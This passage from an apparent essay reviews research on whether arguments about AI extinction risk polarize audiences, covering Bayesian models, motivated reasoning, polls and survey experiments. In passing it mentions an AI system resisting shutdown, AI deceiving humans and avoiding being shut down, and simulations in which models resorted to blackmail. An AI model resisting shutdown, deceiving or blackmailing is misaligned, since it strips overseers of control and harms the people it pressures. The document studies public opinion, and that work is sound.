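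The argument is weakest over the long run. Someone who gives a claim a 50% chance but predicts that they will end up 90% sure of it can't also expect the whole process to make them more accurate. Dorst shows that each step can still look worthwhile at the time if the person forgets the details of earlier puzzles. He adds that they can't correct the drift afterward, because they don't know which of their judgments are too high. This answer is less convincing for P(doom), since a listener who knows about the drift could lower or raise that one rough number. Kelly's advice to become less confident seems better here.

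### What these models do not excuse

A theorist who can choose people's background beliefs after seeing how they responded can make almost any response look rational. Jern and colleagues reply that some patterns of response would be irrational under any background beliefs, such as a gambler becoming surer that a roulette wheel favors red whether the ball lands on red, black or green. Similarly, if a skeptic feels reassured when researchers catch an AI system resisting shutdown, but would also have felt reassured had it not resisted, no consistent set of beliefs can justify both reactions.

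This reply rules out only the most extreme bias. A theorist can still explain any listener's response to just one result by inventing a level of trust in tests that fits it. The explanation is much more convincing if researchers measure that trust before announcing the result.

Counting a prior twice is still an error. In the AI example, a listener's opinion about the danger enters the calculation once, as the old odds. Because V is independent of the danger, being worried is no reason to distrust the tests. If both listeners know nothing about testing and give V a probability of 50%, a pass should lower the skeptic's estimate of the danger from 10% to about 8% and the worried listener's from 50% to 44%. A worried listener who reasons that AI is probably dangerous, so the pass was probably a trick, so AI is even more dangerous than they thought, has counted the same worry twice.

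Lord and his colleagues thought their students had made this kind of mistake. Jern and colleagues answer that people can sometimes legitimately use a belief to dismiss a result, then count the remaining evidence as support for that belief, as in the medical puzzle. But they agree that people become overconfident if they reject the unwelcome result completely instead of allowing some chance that it is right.

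### Why common experiments cannot identify bias

If divergence doesn't prove bias, researchers need another way to detect bias. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the two usual experimental designs often fail to provide one.

In the first design, researchers describe the same study to everyone but tell some people it reached a conclusion they like and others that it reached one they dislike. Like Coppock's imagined climate skeptics, though, people may doubt a study because its conclusion surprises them, not because they dislike that conclusion.

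In the second design, researchers attribute the same information to a politician from the person's own party or from the opposing party. This changes both how much people want to believe the information and how much they trust its source. Random assignment doesn't solve either problem, because the treatment still changes two things at once and researchers can't tell which one affected the answers.

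In *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, the political scientist Andrew Little shows that, in a common way of modeling motivated reasoning, every motivated reasoner can be matched with an unbiased one who starts from a different prior and reaches identical beliefs after any evidence. Suppose the evidence a listener has seen supports a P(doom) of 10%, but wishful thinking roughly halves the odds, so they say 5%. They then hear an argument with a likelihood ratio of 2. If wishful thinking still reduces the odds by the same factor, they will say about 9.5%, as would an unbiased listener who started at 5%.

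Comparing how skeptics and worriers respond to an argument therefore can't show whether either group is reasoning toward a conclusion it wants, so people should be cautious about the accusations of bias that both sides of the AI debate make. But Little's result also means that Jern and colleagues can show only that an unbiased person could have responded in a certain way, not that the people who did so were unbiased.

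### Designs that could tell the difference

One solution is to give people evidence that has a correct interpretation. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) describes a design in which people answer a factual question with a number they think is as likely to be too high as too low. A source of unknown reliability then tells them that the truth is higher or lower. Since they thought either was equally likely, the message gives them no reason to trust the source more or less. People still tend to trust it more when the message favors the answer they would like. This is good evidence of motivated reasoning, but the method requires a question with a known answer, so it can't be used for P(doom).

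Another approach is to change the motive while keeping the information the same. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, reports that scholars now mostly agree that a valid test has to do this. Little and Nunnari do it by changing the order of events. An unbiased person should reach the same final opinion regardless of the order in which they learn things, but a motive can distort only what a person reads after acquiring that motive.

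In the first study, 1,500 Americans considered real ballot proposals. Some learned which party's politicians supported a proposal before reading a reason for or against it, and others learned this afterward. As is usual in such studies, people rated reasons that fit their existing view about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale than reasons that conflicted with it. But the order made no detectable difference to their final opinions, so the biased ratings probably came from their existing beliefs rather than from party loyalty distorting what they read.

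In the second study, participants were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposal. When they learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing for the proposal ended up about 7% more likely to support it than those arguing against it. The difference was nearly 12% when they knew their side from the start. This suggests that speakers in an AI debate may be at greater risk of motivated reasoning than the audience.

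Order can also affect opinions simply because people best remember the first and last things they hear. No method, including this one, is likely to detect a motive that shaped someone's prior long before the experiment.

An experiment on AI could combine these ideas by asking people for their P(doom) and their trust in safety tests, then randomly telling them that a model had passed or failed. If differing background beliefs explain why people diverge, their trust in tests should predict which way they move, and groups that become more worried after a pass should become less worried after a failure. The researchers could also assign each person a side to argue, telling a random half before the news and the rest after it. If the two groups ended up with different opinions, differing priors couldn't be the reason, because random assignment would have given both groups the same priors on average.

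## Whether opinions about AI extinction are too new to polarize

Much of the research on polarization concerns topics that people have argued about for years, such as gun control and the death penalty. Most people have spent far less time thinking about AI extinction. If people polarize because they defend views they already hold, someone without a view has nothing to defend and should judge both sides' arguments more or less evenly. In Taber and Lodge's research, students with weak views hardly polarized, which fits this idea.

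The claim that opinions about AI extinction are too new to polarize depends on most people having no firm opinion about it, and on people needing a firm opinion before they can divide over a topic. Surveys can test the first part, and experiments on an earlier technology cast doubt on the second.

### Answers without attitudes

The political scientist Philip Converse gave the classic evidence that people answer survey questions on subjects they have no real opinion about. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he used a survey that asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. Many people switched sides between interviews, though the totals changed little. Their 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers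 did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1956 answers should have predicted less well. Converse concluded that a small group held firm opinions on this question and that most of the others answered almost at random, giving what he called non-attitudes.

Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that people with stable opinions can give varying answers to a vague question. When he corrected for this, opinions looked much more stable.

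John Zaller offered a compromise in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his model, people collect "considerations", which are reasons for leaning one way or the other. Whether they come across a message depends on how closely they follow the news. They then accept it unless they notice that it conflicts with their values, which people who know little about a topic often don't. When a pollster asks a question, people answer from whichever considerations come to mind at that moment.

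Suppose someone holds ten considerations about AI, six worrying and four reassuring, and answers a survey by recalling three at random and going with the majority. They will say "worried" two times out of three. If a pollster asks them twice, the two answers will differ 44% of the time, even though they have learned nothing in between.

Now both hear a debate with three new warnings and three new replies. One distrusts big business and accepts all the warnings but only one reply. The other dislikes regulation and accepts all the replies but only one warning. The first now says "worried" about 73% of the time and the second 50%. The debate moved them apart even though they began with identical considerations and neither had a firm opinion about AI. Zaller's model therefore supports the first part of the claim but not the second.

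Psychologists call the firmness of an opinion attitude strength and break it into components, including how certain people are, how important the topic is to them, how much they know about it, how quickly their opinion comes to mind, and whether they have mixed feelings. These components don't always go together. For example, someone can be quite sure that AI won't kill everyone and never think about it again.

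### How firm opinions about AI are

In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would end the human race. In total, 46% were concerned, with 19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. An earlier question in the same poll had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which could have raised the figure. YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 people, which moved that question later, asked about eight other threats as well, and let people say that AI extinction was impossible. Again, 46% were very or somewhat concerned.

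Later that month, a Rethink Priorities (2023) poll of 2,444 Americans suggested much less concern. Only 4% picked AI as the likeliest cause of human extinction, compared with 42% who picked nuclear war, and 72% worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. About 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. When YouGov asked without giving a deadline, 44% said extinction from AI was at least somewhat likely.

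Someone who gives AI a small chance of ending humanity can be concerned when asked, think nuclear war is more likely, and seldom worry about either. So the gap between 46% and 4% doesn't prove that people were making up their answers.

Other results from the same period are harder to explain that way. In its second poll, YouGov first asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were concerned. When it then asked about nuclear weapons ending the human race, 66% were concerned. Extinction from any cause should worry at least as many people as extinction from one cause, but naming a threat brings it to mind, as Zaller's model would predict. Rethink Priorities also found that 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, and compared this with 9% in a Monmouth University poll from earlier in 2023. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and offered fewer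 possible answers.

Some changes in wording made little difference. YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was 57% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it cited the warning in an open letter, and 60% when it added the critics' reply. Only about a third of the sample answered each version, so these differences are too small to mean much.

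These polls are more than three years old, and people have heard a lot about AI since. The newer evidence is mixed. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, the same share as in the summer of 2023. As Converse found, though, many people can change their answers while the total stays the same.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a better test, because it asked 1,241 people the same questions in early 2026 and again about four months later. Their answers about AI's likely impact on the country over ten years had a correlation of 0.64 between the two surveys. If nobody's real opinion changed, about 64% of the variation in answers reflected lasting differences between people and the rest was noise. Converse's policy questions mostly produced correlations between about 0.3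 and 0.5, though over two years and on a somewhat different measure. People's answers about AI's impact were also nearly as stable as their reports of how often they used AI, which had a correlation of only 0.66.

Answers would not be this stable if the public had no attitudes about AI. However, the figure leaves out about 150 people, apparently because they answered "not sure" at least once. The survey also didn't ask about extinction, and opinions on a remote possibility are probably less stable than opinions on AI in general.

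People can also change their minds quickly when an AI topic becomes concrete. In the same survey, opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% in four months, increasing among both Democrats and Republicans. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes toward AI improved for two years and then became less positive in 2026, especially among young adults.

Opinions about AI extinction look weakest on importance. The Argument's *NEW POLL* (2026) surveyed 3,008 registered voters around the start of June. About 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of voters expected extinction and still left AI off their list, so only about two of the 27 percentage points were voters who listed it. Those who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely than other voters to call AI a top issue.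 Some may think the danger is far off or that politicians can't do anything about it. Even so, most of them probably don't hold the view with much conviction.

Even people who take an interest in the risk are only moderately certain about it. Before the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares surveyed, attendees rated their confidence in their own estimates of the risk at an average of 2.72 out of 5.

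However, opinions on AI in general seem to be settling. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* (2026) reports that the share of Americans unsure whether AI's promise or its risks better described their view fell from about 15–17% to about 9% by 2026. If new topics are safe from polarization, AI may not stay safe for much longer.

### When people who knew nothing took sides

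Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the atomic and molecular scale, was once very unfamiliar to the public. In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008) studied how people reacted when they first heard about its benefits and risks together. *Nature Nanotechnology* published the experiment in 2009.

In December 2006, the researchers surveyed about 1,850 American adults online. More than 80% of those in the comparison group had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Everyone read a short neutral description of it. About 350 people also read two paragraphs in random order, one on benefits such as stronger materials, new medical treatments and cheaper energy, and one on possible harm from breathing in tiny particles and from invisible monitoring devices. People then said whether the benefits would slightly or greatly outweigh the risks,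 or the reverse.

The researchers had also used 30 questions to measure people's values on two scales. One runs from "hierarchs," who are comfortable with authority and differences in rank, to "egalitarians," who want them reduced. The other runs from "individualists," who want people left to run their own lives, to "communitarians," who put the group's needs first. Combining the scales gives four types. Answers in the table run from 1 to 4, with higher scores more favorable to nanotechnology.

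| Type | No information | Balanced information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |

Among people who had read the information, hierarchical individualists were 0.24 points more favorable than egalitarian communitarians, while among those who had not, they were 0.08 points less favorable. The overall average barely differed between readers and non-readers, so a pollster who looked only at totals would have missed this effect.

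This was not attitude polarization in the strict sense, because the groups did not start with opposed views of nanotechnology. Kuhn and Lao would probably say that people were articulating a position. That distinction may not reassure someone organizing a debate, since the audience still ended up divided.

The effect was small, though. The total swing was 0.32 points on a scale spanning three points, and every group stayed near the middle. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach statistical significance in the predicted direction. Even so, the split between hierarchs and egalitarians was significant only at the looser 10% level. Democrats and Republicans did not divide significantly.

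*Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) describes a second experiment, which repeated the test in 2007 with about 800 people in a format closer to a debate. Half of them read two arguments, one for suspending nanotechnology until scientists had studied the risks and one for continuing in the meantime. The gap between individualists and communitarians was 0.22 points wider on a six-point scale among these readers than among people who read no arguments. But the gap between hierarchs and egalitarians was only 0.06 points wider, which was not significant, and liberals and conservatives did not move apart at all. The original result therefore looks most reliable for individualism.

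In the first experiment, information about nanotechnology did not make people view it more favorably on average. Many observers had expected the public to warm to nanotechnology as it learned more, because polls showed that people who knew about it tended to like it. The comparison group showed the same pattern. Of those already familiar with nanotechnology, 81% thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. This was because people with individualistic values were more likely both to like nanotechnology and to have read about it.

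The same caution applies to AI, where the pattern is reversed. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published the results. Among people who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do, 79% called possible human extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. Learning about AI may have worried people, but people who were already worried may also have learned more. The quiz also biases the comparison, because it gave points for knowing that AI can deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down.

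### How a new topic borrows an old attitude

People who have never thought about nanotechnology may still have thought a lot about factories, pollution and government inspectors. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) attributes the split to people's attitudes toward commerce. Individualists admire commerce, so they tend to doubt that a product is dangerous, since accepting the danger would justify restrictions. Egalitarians tend to blame commerce for inequality, so they find it easier to believe that it also endangers people's health. Neither group needs to know anything about nanotechnology to have a feeling about it. About 90% of people in the first experiment gave an opinion on its risks and benefits, though few had heard much about it.

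The second experiment gave more direct evidence of this borrowing. People who worried more about global warming and nuclear power rated nanotechnology riskier than people who worried less, by 0.22 points among those who read no arguments and by 0.41 points among those who read both arguments. The arguments seem to have helped people see which older issue nanotechnology resembled.

Such polarization need not be irrational, as Jern and colleagues argue, because people who judge past warnings about technology differently bring different background beliefs to a new warning.

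A third experiment that Kahan and Rejeski describe suggests that how a technology is described affects which attitude people borrow. When the description emphasized consumer goods, individualists saw more benefits, while egalitarians and communitarians saw more risks. When it emphasized using nanotechnology to monitor pollution, the pattern reversed. A speaker who introduces AI as a product billionaires are rushing to sell might therefore divide an audience differently from one who introduces it as something governments want to control.

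In *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions About Emergent Technologies* (2011), James Druckman and Toby Bolsen studied what happens after people have formed a first opinion. They asked people about genetically modified food and carbon nanotubes, which are tiny tubes with possible uses in solar power. Some people read arguments about energy or health, with or without supporting facts. One fact was that mice injected with large amounts of nanotubes had reacted as they do to asbestos.

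Adding facts to the arguments made them little more persuasive, and facts mattered no more than background influences such as people's values. When Druckman and Bolsen later gave people new information, those who had formed clear opinions interpreted it in favor of their first view (biased assimilation). This fits the idea that people without a firm opinion are more open, but it also suggests that they stop being open soon after they form one, even if they based it on a few sentences.

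Researchers who study AI debates could easily miss this kind of division. In the usual equation, d measures whether people with a high prior move differently from people with a low one. Suppose individualists and communitarians both start with an average P(doom) of 20%, and after a debate the individualists average 15% and the communitarians 25%. If people's values were unrelated to their priors, d would be zero, and the researchers would report no polarization. To find the split, they would have to measure people's values before the debate and compare the groups.

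### Which older attitudes AI could borrow

People's opinions about AI extinction could follow their attitudes toward technology companies, since a few companies build the most powerful AI systems and their leaders are often in the news. In Bryson Gillette's survey, people with low quiz scores most often wanted technology companies to decide how to develop advanced AI, and they were also the least likely to treat extinction as a reason not to build it. The minority who were content for development of expert-level AI to continue under current conditions also favored leaving decisions to the companies. Both results suggest that trust in companies goes with less concern, but they compare group averages, so they can't show that the individuals who trust the companies worry less about extinction.

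Rethink Priorities found that people who thought AI was more likely to cause human extinction within fifty years were also more likely to support a pause on some AI research. But the link between expecting extinction and wanting a federal agency to regulate AI was not robust. Americans who usually dislike regulation may not yet apply that attitude to AI. In the Annenberg survey, 58% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats said the government had done too little to regulate it.

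Religion could affect opinions in either direction. A believer might expect God to decide when the world ends, or might see AI as part of that ending. In YouGov's second poll, 42% of Americans were concerned about an act of God wiping out humanity, almost as many as were concerned about AI. But there is little sign so far that religious attitudes divide people over AI. *What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, surveyed 403 Americans in October 2025. Neither religiosity nor politics predicted people's overall concern, though those who called themselves more spiritual were slightly more concerned. However, the survey measured overall concern as an average across 16 topics, from deepfakes to superintelligence, that did not include extinction.

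A broader worldview could also influence several of these attitudes. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, sorted 5,255 Americans into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI risks. The groups also differed in their concerns about driving safety, which the researchers take as evidence that people's worldviews shape which risks they see. A simpler explanation is that some people worry about most things, or tend to say in surveys that they do.

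The best evidence concerns attitudes toward experts, though it comes from research on nanotechnology. In the second part of their 2007 experiment, Braman and colleagues attributed the same two arguments to fictional university experts, whose photographs and book titles hinted at their values. When an egalitarian expert argued for suspension and a hierarchical one for continuing, egalitarians and hierarchs moved further apart than when they read the arguments without names. When the experts swapped arguments, egalitarians became the more favorable group. When people were equally likely to see either kind of expert on either side, the division almost disappeared.

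Newcomers to the AI debate may likewise side with whichever speaker resembles them. Bryson Gillette found that Americans trust university researchers most for guidance on AI safety, but an audience can still guess a professor's politics. If a labor activist warns of extinction and a venture capitalist replies, listeners could divide over business and inequality without having thought much about extinction. To avoid this, an organizer could put a labor activist and a venture capitalist on each side.

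## Survey experiments with AI extinction arguments and rebuttals

Researchers have run a handful of experiments on how people respond to the claim that AI could end humanity. Most gave participants only the warning. In two, some participants also read a rebuttal. The more revealing of these is a set of small, informal polls that confused the people who ran them.

### What happened when AI Impacts added counterarguments

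*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. About 570 Americans took part, 500 of them in the largest poll. Each person first estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to make humanity "go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the likelihood again. Their estimates should be higher than they would be for extinction alone, because the question also includes disempowerment and assumes that someone builds very advanced AI.

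Ten of the eleven arguments appear in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, each with counterarguments. The eleventh was a control. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

| Argument | In brief | A listed counterargument | Success in raising P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
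| Human non-alignment | AI gives some people the power to create a future most others would hate | Anything that empowers people has this problem | Best group |
| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up the invention of other dangerous technologies and spreads them | People may not use a technology just because it exists | Best group |
| Speed | Events move too fast for people to make real choices | AI could speed up human decisions too | Best group |
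| Second species | Humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, and AI will surpass humans | Elephants are much cleverer than beetles but don't clearly dominate them | Middle group |
| Competent agents | Very capable AI systems will have goals that are bad for people | It is unclear that they will tend to have such goals | Middle group |
| Inferiority | People hand most decisions to AI because it decides better | People don't usually lose power to software that outperforms them | Middle group |
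| Black boxes | Nobody understands how AI systems work inside, so they may go badly wrong | People have long used biological products they didn't understand | Worst group |
| Large impacts | AI will change a great deal, and big changes bring big risks | Electricity production has big effects too | Worst group |
| Competition | AI will intensify rivalries that can leave everyone worse off | It is unclear how AI will affect most rivalries | Worst group |
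| Music (control) | AI might contribute a lot to music | None | Worst group |
| Expert opinion | Experts give extinction or disempowerment a real chance | Most of these experts have no proven forecasting skill | Worst of all |

The ranking is rough, because 500 people spread over eleven arguments is only about 45 people each.

In the first poll, people mostly lowered their P(doom) after reading arguments that were supposed to raise it. AI Impacts now thinks the counterarguments were responsible. Of the 40 people who saw the counterarguments, 21 lowered their P(doom), 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. If the 28 who changed their answer had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this lopsided would happen about 1% of the time (sign test, p ≈ 0.013).

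AI Impacts then ran polls without the counterarguments. In the largest, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3%, apparently meaning percentage points. With 500 people, roughly 100 raised their estimate and 75 lowered it, for which the same test gives p ≈ 0.07. So there is stronger evidence that people lowered their estimates after reading both sides than that they raised them after reading only the arguments.

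If the two sides had canceled out, about as many people's answers would have gone up as down. They may not have canceled because most people already had a rough idea of the case for worry, if only from films, and had allowed for it in their first answer, so the counterarguments may have been the only new information. Another possible reason is that the counterarguments came last and nobody answered them. A commenter on the AI Impacts post suggested following each counterargument with a response to see whether the shift would disappear or reverse again.

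### Why the polls can't show who moved

The average can fall under every pattern in the dispute about polarization. Suppose 20 of the 40 people started out skeptical and 20 worried. The invented figures below show three ways the two groups could have produced the same totals of 21 down, 7 up and 12 unchanged.

| Pattern | Skeptics: down / up / same | Worried: down / up / same |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 10 / 4 / 6 | 11 / 3 / 6 |
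| Convergent | 5 / 6 / 9 | 16 / 1 / 3 |
| Divergent | 17 / 0 / 3 | 4 / 7 / 9 |

AI Impacts did not break down the results by starting estimate. Someone could do so from the individual answers it released, but 40 people are far too few to tell these patterns apart. A person who starts at 1% can also lower their estimate by at most one percentage point, which would make skeptics look more resistant to the rebuttals than they were.

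The largest poll offers a better opportunity, because the people who read about music can serve as a control group. An analyst could use their answers to correct the other groups' changes for regression to the mean. Only about 45 people read about music, though, and nobody in that poll saw a rebuttal.

Even the shift in the average is less certain than the sign test suggests. AI Impacts changed the poll between rounds rather than randomly assigning people to see counterarguments, so the people, the date or the format could account for some of the difference. People answered by typing a number, moving a slider or pressing a button for a range such as 5–25%. Those using sliders changed their answers much more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Of the 40 people who saw counterarguments, 70% changed their answer, compared with 35% in the largest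 poll. The counterarguments may have made people reconsider, or more of the 40 may have been using sliders.

People who used buttons also started with much lower estimates. Nathan Young, who helped run the polls, suspects that seeing buttons for "<1%" and "1–5%" made low answers feel more acceptable. Across formats, the average starting estimate was 24% and the median was 11%. If using buttons instead of a slider affects answers this much, an average change of 1.3 points deserves little weight.

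The ratings are also hard to interpret. The music argument was rated among the three most compelling of the eleven but was among the three worst at raising P(doom). Perhaps people were only agreeing that AI will make music. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their P(doom) from 26% to 0%. Coppock warns against assuming that people who dislike an argument haven't learned from it. These answers suggest it is just as easy to assume wrongly that people who rate an argument highly were persuaded by it.

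Another commenter pointed out a simpler explanation for the failure of the expert opinion argument. The poll's version gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction. At least half of the people started at 11% or more, so this figure gave them a reason to worry less, while it gave anyone who started at 1% a reason to worry more. Both could sensibly move toward 5%, but a researcher who assumed that the argument should raise everyone's estimate would count the decreases as backfire. Speakers who quote expert estimates to alarm an audience may therefore reassure the people who are already worried.

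### A randomized test with one sentence from each side

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned people to read one sentence in favor of AI, one against it, both or neither. Their nationally representative survey of 1,936 Americans took place in March 2020, well before ChatGPT. The first sentence was about AI making people safer and solving the world's problems. The second was about its dangers and ended with the claim that AI "could spell the end of humanity". People who read both saw them in random order. Everyone then answered three questions, about developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, which the researchers averaged into a scale of support for AI from 0 to 4.

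| What people read | Number of people | Average support | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sentence | 469 | 2.50 | 0.93 |
| Benefits only | 504 | 2.59 | 0.91 |
| Dangers only | 490 | 2.41 | 0.93 |
| Both | 473 | 2.55 | 0.86 |

The group that read both sentences had an average response close to that of the group that read neither. But neither sentence had a significant effect on its own, so there was little effect for the other to cancel. Only the difference between the two groups that read a single sentence was statistically significant. Bingaman and colleagues therefore don't claim to have found that competing messages neutralize each other.

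The standard deviations in the last column are more useful here because they measure how widely answers are scattered, which a polarizing debate should increase. If reading both sentences had moved the more supportive half of the group up by 0.1 points and the other half down by 0.1, the standard deviation would have risen from 0.93 to about 1.01. Instead it was 0.86, slightly lower than in the group that read nothing, though the difference could be chance. This is decent evidence that the two sentences didn't polarize people's general views of AI, but it doesn't show whether particular groups, such as religious and secular people, moved apart without widening the overall spread.

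Two sentences are a very weak version of a debate, and the researchers asked about support for AI, not the chance of extinction. Pictures made some difference, though they had no clear effect by themselves. Support was highest (2.70) among people who read about benefits and saw images of Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, and lowest (2.22) among those who read about dangers and saw murderous machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films.

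### What warnings do on their own

The remaining experiments gave people no rebuttal, so they can't show how a debate affects its audience. They can test part of the argument that debate hardens people's views, namely that skeptics will hold their view more firmly when someone tells them AI could kill everyone.

The largest set of experiments comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants saw five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, except for a control group that saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that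 they would differ in topic but not in style.

Hoes and Gilardi were mainly interested in a common rebuttal, the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's answers compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after they adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

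| Belief | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Immediate harms are likely within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

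The headlines made people somewhat more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The only sign that they distracted people from immediate harms is the −0.42 result in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after adjustment and did not appear in the third. In every group, people still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. People therefore don't seem to have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two, and critics who want more attention for present harms have little reason to fear that extinction warnings will reduce it.

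This design could have detected a backfire large enough to reverse the average effect, and there was none. It could also have detected whether liberals and conservatives reacted differently, because Hoes and Gilardi recruited samples balanced for ideology. However, the results in their article are averages over all participants, which are consistent with liberals and conservatives moving in parallel but don't establish that they did. The data are public, so it would be easy to compare the effects by ideology.

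A smaller experiment gives a better view of the skeptics in the audience. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, by Johanna, describes a University of Oxford master's dissertation on how emotional tone affects views of existential risk. The study assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic AI. The fearful article covered only the dangers, the hopeful one emphasized promising ways of reducing them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope. Participants then rated the existential risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high).

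The fearful article raised the ratings most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Only a third as many people chose 1 as in the control group, and the share who chose 7 rose from 2% to 9%. If frightening articles made committed skeptics more resistant, the number of people at 1 should have held steady or grown. Johanna did not ask for people's views beforehand, so the experiment can't rule out that some mild skeptics moved from 2 to 1, but clearly more people left 1 than moved to it.

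People also found the fearful article less credible than the others, but it still moved them the most. This is what Coppock would expect. The mixed article's effect fell in the middle, which looks a little like cancellation, but its hopeful half was not a rebuttal because it discussed managing the danger and did not deny it.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, which people found more credible and which left them more confident that regulation would work. But the differences between the three articles were too small to be significant. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The study also used only one article for each tone, so any other difference between the articles could also explain the results.

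### Newer readings and a test on experts

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave much longer warnings to people with no background in computer science. Their main experiment tested whether describing AI systems as if they were people changes readers' opinions, and they found little or no effect among 718 readers. Another 97 people read what the researchers called the "Doomsday" packet. It contained excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a news article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to speak about the dangers, and a report by the AI company Anthropic on simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail.

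After reading the packet, people thought worse of AI's effect on society and were less confident that testing could make AI safe. Hou and colleagues measure the evidence with Bayes factors, which are how many times more likely the data are if opinions changed than if they didn't. These were about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for testing, so both changes look real. The result was inconclusive for the belief closest to extinction, that humans could lose control of AI.

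The second finding has two problems. The researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, so the later questions may simply have drawn gloomier answers. They also looked only at the change within the Doomsday group, when they could have compared it with the change among the 718 people who read neutral articles.

If the finding is right, one-sided reading could make two people more likely to diverge over evidence they see after a debate, even if it makes neither of them stubborn. On Jern and colleagues' account, people who trust safety tests to different degrees can end up further apart after seeing the same result. Someone who has read the Doomsday packet will probably be less reassured when a new model passes its tests than they would have been before reading it.

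Experts might be harder to persuade than the public. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI researchers and engineers to rate nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after a short reading. Each participant was randomly assigned either a passage by the AI scientist Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI. Participants became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were not statistically significant, and the study did not detect a larger effect from the warnings than from the *WIRED* article.

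The experiment is too small to support Field's suggestion that experts have settled worldviews and may be defensive about them. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text. A comparison between groups of that size would usually miss an effect of half a standard deviation, and Coppock estimates that the typical effect of a persuasive article is a tenth of a standard deviation. Experts who updated as much as everyone else would have produced the same result, so the study had no realistic chance of distinguishing parallel movement from divergence.

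### Whether people shut out talk of extinction

Some campaigners believe extinction is the wrong thing to talk about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid reminders of death and that a blunt warning makes them cling to their existing worldview, which would explain how a warning could backfire. The researchers asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

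Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and were worst or second-worst in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of six.

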